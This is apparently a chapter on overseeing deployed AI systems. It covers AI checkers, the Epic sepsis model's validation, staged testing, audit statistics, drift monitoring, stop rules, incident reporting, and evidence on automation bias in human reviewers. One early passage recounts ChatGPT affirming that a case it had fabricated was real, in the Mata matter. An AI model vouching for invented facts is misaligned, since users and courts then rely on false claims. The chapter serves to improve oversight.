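A second AI system can check every output at low cost and without fatigue. It is well suited to finding contradictions, comparing claims with a source document and flagging what a human reviewer should look at first. It can also search a whole medical file for facts that a summary left out, which a busy doctor may never do.

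The main limit of using a second AI system as a checker is that both systems can make the same error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the checker's mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, it would catch 90% of the errors and miss five. But if 20 of the errors come from a rule that both systems misunderstand, the checker misses those 20 and three of the other 30, or 23 in total. A third system with the same misunderstanding could catch at most three more.

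Asking a model to check its own output is especially unreliable. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether a fabricated case it had cited was real, and it answered yes. A separate verifier does better but can still be confidently wrong, as the one in Cho and Sun's experiment sometimes was.

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but the models can still agree on a wrong answer. Choudhuri and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google independently sort developers' comments into categories. The models' agreement with one another averaged 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers also sorted 70 of the comments, and their agreement with the models' majority choice was 0.81. The gap between the two figures means little because they use different statistics and samples, but only the comparison with the researchers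 could have revealed a mistake that all three models made.

Naito objects to using a second AI to check outputs, arguing that a fallible verifier must itself be verified, and that a person who approves an output because the verifier passed it certifies something nobody has reviewed. The first argument would also rule out human reviewers, who are fallible but still useful. The second is stronger, since a caseworker who signs a decision because a second AI found no problem adds no further check.

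A checker is most useful when it has evidence that the first system lacked. For example, a checker that looks up a legal brief's citations in a database of judgments can expose an invented case, even if the same model wrote the brief. If it only rereads the brief, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be the source of the mistake. A deployer can estimate how much a checker catches by testing it on past outputs that people have already found to be wrong. Planted errors are a less reliable test because they may be easier to spot than the errors AI systems make on their own.

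## Measuring errors before and after deployment

Correcting a wrong benefit decision helps that claimant, but unless someone records the correction, nobody learns how common the mistake is. Suppose an office records its corrections and finds 60 in March. Of these, 45 concern claimants with two jobs, and nearly all came after a software update on the 9th. These patterns would not be visible in any single file. The record shows how often errors occur, what type they are, whom they affect and when they began, which is usually enough to find the cause.

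*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "systemic" oversight. Unlike reviewing a single output, it can show that the system itself needs retraining or redesign.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company published a large test.

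*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and only 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

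The usual measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Most of the gap came from how an error was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

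In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Early predictions are the ones a doctor could use, but they are harder to make because less is known about the patient.

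Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients.

The new version of the sepsis prediction model performs better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had tuned the new version. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

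Those figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model's scores became reliable. The scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

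As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Testing in stages

Measurement should start with a written definition of an error, set before anyone sees results, because results might tempt people to choose a flattering definition. The definition should cover how serious each kind of error is, who decides the correct answer, and when a correct answer comes too late to count. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal that stops a family's income should be classed separately from a misspelt name and never counted in the same total.

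The deployer then tests the system on its own past cases, because another organisation's results are not enough. The threshold at which Epic's system caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases and had no warning of the problem.

The next step is a *silent run*, in which the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. This reveals faults that a cleaned-up set of past cases can hide, such as test results that reach the system six hours late. The system also doesn't affect outcomes during the run, because staff work as they did before. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, ran Epic's new sepsis model this way in 2024. However, a silent run can't show how staff will respond to the system's outputs.

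In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used the Tufts scores to show that the measured rate of false alerts also depends on what is counted. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience, and a hospital that knew only the first might deploy a system that its staff soon learn to ignore.

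After a silent run, the deployer can release the system to a few users and then to more. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic did this with 17 radiology programs it had built. The team first checked that the right scans reached each program and that results came back in time. Volunteer radiologists then tried the program in their normal work. If it was safe and useful, the clinic usually released it at one site before extending it to others. When only one site uses a program, an error harms fewer people, and the deployer can compare that site with the others.

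### How many cases are enough

If a system errs on a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who finds no errors wants to know the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced such a clean result. The convention is to reject any rate that would have done so less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving it gives, very nearly,

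highest plausible error rate = 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Both figures apply only when there are no errors. One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A small sample with no errors is only weak evidence that errors are rare. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 50 cases has only a 39% chance of containing any error. An office that tests 50 cases and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

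Ordinary testing usually misses rare, severe errors. Suppose an office decides 200,000 claims a year, and in 1 claim in 20,000 the system merges two people's files and stops the wrong person's payments. That would happen about ten times a year, but a test on 1,000 claims would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such claim.

Testers can look for errors in the kinds of cases where they are likely. For example, if the system wrongly merges files only when two claimants share a name and date of birth, testers can collect or invent 300 such pairs. If it wrongly merges one pair in ten, they should see about 30 errors. This test can show that the fault exists, but the office can't work out its rate among ordinary claims without also knowing how common such pairs are. Tests like this also find only faults that somebody thought of. For other faults, the office has to rely on limits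 outside the model, such as a rule against stopping payments without notifying the claimant.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the person marking the cases recognises every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 cases shows an error rate of at most 1.25%.

### Auditing the outputs nobody questioned

An office must check a random sample of all outputs, including those that looked fine, to find the background errors that complaints don't reveal. Somebody has to work out the right answer for each sampled case from scratch. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends this for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, with radiologists reading a random selection of the images the software classified as normal. Without this check, a missed tumour would not come to light until the patient fell ill, and might not be found even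 then.

The sample can include a larger share of the outputs where errors do the most harm. If a fifth of decisions are refusals and these do the most harm when wrong, an office with time for 600 audits could examine 300 refusals and 300 grants. It then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. If it finds errors in 4% of the refusals and 1% of the grants, the estimated overall error rate is 1.6% (0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1%). Pooling the 600 files without weighting would give 2.5%, which is too high.

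### What an average hides

At Tufts, Epic's new model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall but 35% among patients under 34. Only 54 of these younger patients had sepsis, so the true figure could be from about a quarter to a half, but even half is well below the overall rate. The overall rate barely reflects younger patients because they made up 5% of the cases.

Tuttle and colleagues' results for older patients suggest the cause. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34 but 32% of those over 69. It ranked younger patients by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the oldest group. The problem therefore seems to be less the model than the use of one alert threshold for everyone. Young patients rarely score high, even when they are becoming seriously ill. A lower threshold for them would catch more cases but cause more false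 alarms, a tradeoff that the 62% figure alone does not show.

Grouping patients in other ways showed little difference. The model's results at Tufts were similar for men and women and across racial groups, and Wong and colleagues found no group at their four health systems for which the model did much better or worse than the group's underlying rate of sepsis would suggest. A deployer can't tell in advance which groupings will matter, so it should choose the groups before testing and include some that the law doesn't mention, such as people with two jobs. If it tests enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so it should check any bad result on a fresh sample.

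Each group needs its own sample. If an audit finds no errors in 300 claims, 15 of them from refugees, it shows that the error rate is at most 1% for claimants as a whole, but only that it is at most 18% for refugees.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or repeated. Suppose 100 caseworkers each misread 1% of claims more or less at random, while an AI system misreads every claim with a foreign pension and gets all the others right. If 1% of claims include a foreign pension, both have an error rate of 1%. A claimant wrongly refused by a caseworker can apply again, and the chance of two such mistakes in a row is 1 in 10,000. But the AI system will refuse anyone with a foreign pension every time they apply, so the same people bear all the harm.

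Repeated errors are at least easier to repair. Once somebody notices the pattern, one correction fixes every future case, and the office can search its records for everyone already affected. Retraining 100 caseworkers who make unrelated mistakes is much harder. But the office gets this advantage only if it keeps records that would reveal the pattern.

### Drift

A system that passed every test still needs monitoring, because later cases can come to differ from the tested ones, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Detecting this *drift* requires knowing what is normal for the system. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record for each use of a medical AI system. It has nine fields, including the model's version, its inputs and output, who used it, and what happened to the patient afterwards. They tried it on four systems in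 Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In New York, where the records covered 791,319 patients, they showed that a model predicting who would turn up for appointments did worse in severe weather.

Doctors in a Bern intensive care unit complained that an early-warning system sounded too many alarms just after patients arrived. The records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the hospital stopped sending those. The records also revealed a fault that nobody had complained about. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff notice excessive alarms more easily than missing ones. The Bern trial covered only 212 patients and did not test whether the changes made them safer.

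Some failures have nothing to do with accuracy. At the Mayo Clinic, two of the 17 radiology programs stopped running. One stopped because staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the program. The other stopped because of a change to the clinic's computer systems. The team noticed because it receives a weekly count of how often each program runs, plotted on a *control chart*, a graph with limits that mark the normal range of variation. Counting runs is about the easiest form of monitoring, but the clinic began monitoring in earnest only in 2024, more than four years after it released its first program. Many hospitals do less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of American hospitals, 58.1% of which monitored their AI systems after introducing them.

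Accuracy takes longer to monitor, because the correct answer may not be known until months later. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary". If a model predicts whether patients will be alive in 30 days, the hospital can also track how well it predicts survival to day five, and will learn of a problem weeks sooner.

A useful system can appear to be failing. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 15 of the 30 from deteriorating. Only 15 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the model seems half as accurate as it was in the silent run. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect and found that it grows as the model gets better at preventing harm. A hospital that relied on these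 figures alone might switch off a system that was helping patients.

A model can also look accurate because of the harm it causes. If it predicts that certain patients will die regardless of treatment, and doctors therefore treat them less, more of them will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that accuracy measures are not enough to judge a model that influences treatment.

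One solution is to withhold the model's outputs for a few randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on the system. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the additional treatment. Their method worked in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes that treated and untreated patients did not differ in other ways, which no test can confirm. Where neither approach is practical, a hospital should at least track how patients fare as well as how often the model is right.

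### Deciding in advance when to stop

Monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" and a named owner for the monitoring. The deployer should set the rules before release, because afterwards managers will have announced the savings, staff will have moved to other work, and people will explain away bad results.

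The benefits office in the earlier example can base its rule for stopping the system on the cost comparison, which found AI cheaper than caseworkers only if it wrongly denied fewer than 2.7% of cases. Suppose the office audits 1,000 random decisions each quarter and stops the system if it finds 27 or more wrongful denials. If the true rate is still 2%, the office has about a 7% chance each quarter of stopping a system that is working as expected. If the rate has risen to 3.5%, the office has about a 93% chance of catching the increase. Raising the limit to 35 would nearly eliminate false alarms but would miss a 3.5% rate almost half the time. The better limit depends on how much harm a needless stop would do compared with another quarter of wrongful denials.

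The most severe errors should prompt action before there are enough cases to estimate an error rate. A single case of merged files should be enough to suspend automatic decisions until somebody understands the cause. The office also needs to keep caseworkers who can take over, because without them it will be reluctant to stop the system.

### Incidents and near misses

Audits measure common errors, but organisations depend on people to report rare ones. Aviation has the best-developed system for such reporting.

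In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others confidentially report mistakes. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go to the regulator that could punish the people who write them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

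Near misses are valuable because they can reveal the same faults as errors that reach patients, without the harm, and there are more of them. If pharmacists catch nine out of ten wrong doses that an AI system recommends, there are nine near misses for every error that reaches a patient. A duty to report only serious incidents would not cover any of those nine. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since a rise may mean that the system is making more errors or that pharmacists are checking more carefully.

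Such reporting is harder for AI than for flying, because a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it, whereas a caseworker who accepts a wrong score usually doesn't. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays* notes that people rarely report problems even with ordinary medical devices. The hospital that notices a fault usually can't repair it, and the provider that could may not hear of it. In that case, other hospitals with the same software aren't warned, just as TWA wasn't.

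Public databases of AI incidents fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly press reports, lists the Epic sepsis model and includes the Becker's article among its sources. A deployer can use such a database to see which types of failure have already happened elsewhere, decide what to test for, and respond to a supplier who calls a risk theoretical.

A database of AI incidents reported in the press can't show how often AI systems fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times people used a system, and newspapers don't report that. An increase in entries doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because it could equally reflect wider use or more press attention. Entries also differ in scale. The Epic model counts as one incident, although it missed 1,709 cases of sepsis in one hospital system in less than a year, and those cases came to light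 only because researchers looked for them.

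## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Many policies allow a risky use of AI on condition that a person reviews its outputs. Review reduces errors only if the reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. Let

- *e* be the AI's error rate
- *d* be the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct
- *w* be the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn

Then

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

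Suppose an AI system errs on 2% of cases, and reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs. They miss errors in 1% of cases and introduce errors in another 0.98%, so paying for a review of every case lowers the error rate only from 2% to 1.98%.

As an AI system improves, reviewers have to overturn fewer of its correct outputs for their review to remain useful. If the system errs on 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of those errors, they reduce the total number of errors as long as they overturn fewer than 5.6% of its correct outputs. If the system errs on only 0.5% of cases, the limit is about 0.25%. A reviewer who reduced errors before an upgrade can therefore add to them afterward, even when working exactly as before.

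Review looks more worthwhile when the errors it catches cost more than the ones it introduces. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers review 1,000 proposed denials, 20 of them wrong. They catch 10 and turn about 10 correct denials into wrongful grants. At €4,000 for a wrongful denial and €500 for a wrongful grant, the harm falls from €80,000 to about €45,000, although the number of errors is almost the same.

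Policymakers have rarely asked what *d* and *w* are in practice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them laws or bills. The mildest restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress that officials may depart from the machine's output, and the strictest require meaningful human input. Green found that the documents rarely cited evidence that human review works, and concluded from the research available then that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

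### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

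| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment did not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Also, a real product that erred on 12 of 40 scans would soon lose its users' trust.

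Doctors who use language models have a similar problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

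Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because the other half of the cases had no errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but that does not help physicians recognise the mistakes that remain.

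### Where review worked

These experiments measured how AI errors affect the reviewers who are shown them. They did not test how well people and AI perform together across a normal mix of cases, where results are often good.

In a laboratory study at Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 patients' MRI scans. They read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it, while the AI alone was 90.9% accurate. The clinicians corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors and overturned fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses.

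Automation bias still accounted for many of the remaining errors. In 132 of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. These made up 45.5% of the mistakes in the assisted round, though clinicians also used the AI to correct 833 readings they had got wrong without it. The researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI completely and had shown them examples of its mistakes. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers is a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on a system.

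*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were even better at resisting AI errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers found only 12 of those in which a pathologist had lost accuracy by adopting its error.

There is less evidence from ordinary clinical work. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong one.

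### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

People can be more accurate with an AI system's help than alone, but still less accurate than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

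The average combines opposite results. People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. The table below illustrates this with two tasks from the same laboratory, in which the AI was equally accurate, alongside the knee study and a newer dermatology experiment.

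| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing torn knee ligaments | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 71% | 88% | 83% |

The dermatology figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Overall, 37 physicians improved and one got worse. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

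The knee study shows that a person can improve on the results of a more accurate AI if the two make different mistakes. The clinician alone and the AI were both wrong in only 2% of readings, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 98% of the time. With the AI's help, the clinicians reached 96%. In dermatology, such a person would have been right 94% of the time, but the physicians reached only 83%. The clinicians in the knee study may have come closer because they could look at a scan again with the AI's diagnosis in mind, while a physician who doesn't know the answer to a question has less to check the AI's answer against.

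Trials with language models mostly fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In 2025, the same group found that GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about how to manage patients but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone.

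Evidence that AI helps a deployer's staff does not show that the staff make the AI safer. As models improve, the AI will do better alone on more tasks. But accuracy in these experiments counted every error equally, and a reviewer who prevents a few catastrophic errors could be worth having even if average accuracy falls slightly.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Human review is sometimes meant to stop unfair decisions rather than inaccurate ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it does so, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Their pay depended partly on how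 well a chosen job applicant had done at adding numbers or how much a chosen borrower had paid back.

One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

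The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Those who decided alone had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. This is worrying because they still passed on the AI's discrimination, even though they overrode it often enough that anyone counting overrides would have thought their oversight was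 vigorous.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, interviewees said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Payments in the experiment were only a few euros. Real recruiters see more than six facts about a candidate, but they also seldom get an explicit warning that their software discriminates.

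### Why reviewers miss errors

**Rare errors.** People are worse at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, apparently because they gave up looking sooner. In many studies of automation bias, a third or half of the cases contain planted errors, so the results may overstate how well reviewers would catch the errors of a system that is wrong once in 200 cases.

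**Time pressure.** In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. Gaube and colleagues note that employers can add to the pressure by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

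**Persuasive explanations.** An AI's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help the reviewer spot the error. In the dermatology experiment, CORA was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had initially been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The difference is large, although the number of cases is small.

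Sources were still useful overall. Physicians who began with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% when none did. But a source can also seem to support a wrong answer. Results for other kinds of explanation have also been disappointing. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* discusses a *JAMA* study in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that biased AI predictions did to clinicians' accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores across their 106 experiments.

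Even a reviewer who reads the whole file can anchor on the AI's answer. If a system scores an asylum seeker's story as 30% credible, the reviewer may notice the two dates that conflict and overlook the ten that agree.

**Loss of skill.** Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI in 2025. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall. A real loss of skill this large would be surprising over the few months the study covered, so it is important to repeat the study.

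If the effect is real, doctors face the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. Gitau fears a similar decline among pathologists who stop examining routine samples.

### What effective oversight needs

A reviewer who fails may be the wrong person for the job, or may have had no chance of succeeding. Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding to know when to do so, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. *Beyond Automation* (2026), on AI in healthcare, adds time and independence. Put together, these amount to five practical conditions:

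- *Knowledge* of the field and of the system's typical mistakes. A caseworker should know, for example, that the system often misreads foreign pensions.
- *Authority* to change the output without asking permission or suffering for it.
- *Time* to examine the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion.
- *Information* that the AI's output does not already contain, such as the claimant's original documents.
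- *Motivation* to look for errors, which is hard to sustain if nobody ever tells the reviewers whether they were right.

Reviewers need experience, authority, information and time, and a shortage of any one can keep them from catching errors even when they have the others. Suppose a caseworker has twenty years' experience and full authority, but the screen shows only a score of 37 out of 100. The caseworker can overrule the score but has no grounds for doing so. Now suppose the caseworker has the documents but must review 140 files in a seven-hour day, which leaves three minutes per file. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, the caseworker can properly check at most a quarter of the files.

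The professionals in the European Commission's experiment complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would help with both their knowledge and their motivation.

Even good conditions leave a single reviewer with a narrow view. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, therefore divides oversight into three layers:

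- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. A caseworker stops a wrongful denial.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns. An analyst sees that the system denies too many people with two jobs and has it retrained.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer finds that the retraining has not happened and orders it.

The layers depend on one another for information. A caseworker may be the first to suspect a problem with second jobs but cannot retrain the system, and the analyst who can have it retrained may never read a file. The office therefore has to give caseworkers a way to report suspicions and make someone responsible for following them up. The layers also partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. If an error is common, it will show up in the records even if caseworkers catch it only half the time. But the systemic layer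 cannot replace a check beforehand, because a rare error that ruins someone within a day will not show up in the records.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that effective oversight might achieve: people might take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or produce better results with it than either could alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects, because the last is much harder than the others. Organisations can use this framework to plan oversight and spot gaps. Gaube and colleagues tried it on paper in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, but have not shown that organisations using it make fewer errors.

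### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There are many proposed remedies for over-reliance on AI, but fewer tests of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) found that review articles mostly present these remedies as recommendations or design principles, without pooling evidence on whether they work.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that this and other designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with only showing them an explanation, although people disliked the most effective designs more than the others.

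Having reviewers judge first only partly solves the problem. The physicians in the dermatology experiment all recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, but still abandoned correct answers when its sources looked convincing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. Judging first also takes as much work as doing the task without AI, so it suits a small number of serious decisions or a random sample of routine ones.

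#### Planted test errors

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. An office could do the same with AI outputs. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, a caseworker who reviews 50 claims a day will be given about one error a day. Planting two more each day would raise that to three and let the office estimate *d*, the share of errors the caseworker catches.

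Planting errors may make reviewers suspicious of everything. If it raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned from 1% to 1.5%, the final error rate is 2.07%, slightly worse than the AI's 2% with no review. The office therefore has to track both shares. It also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, or reviewers will learn to find only the planted kind.

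#### Workload limits

The argument for limiting workload is mostly common sense, because reviewers cannot check evidence they have no time to open. Some fields already have limits, such as the US federal rule that people who screen cervical smears by eye may examine no more than 100 slides a day. But none of the AI trials described above randomly assigned reviewers to different workloads, so they offer no basis for choosing a limit. An office can find one by timing careful reviews and then checking whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as their daily load rises.

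#### Two reviewers

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take the opening example, and suppose that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Final error rate |
|---|---|
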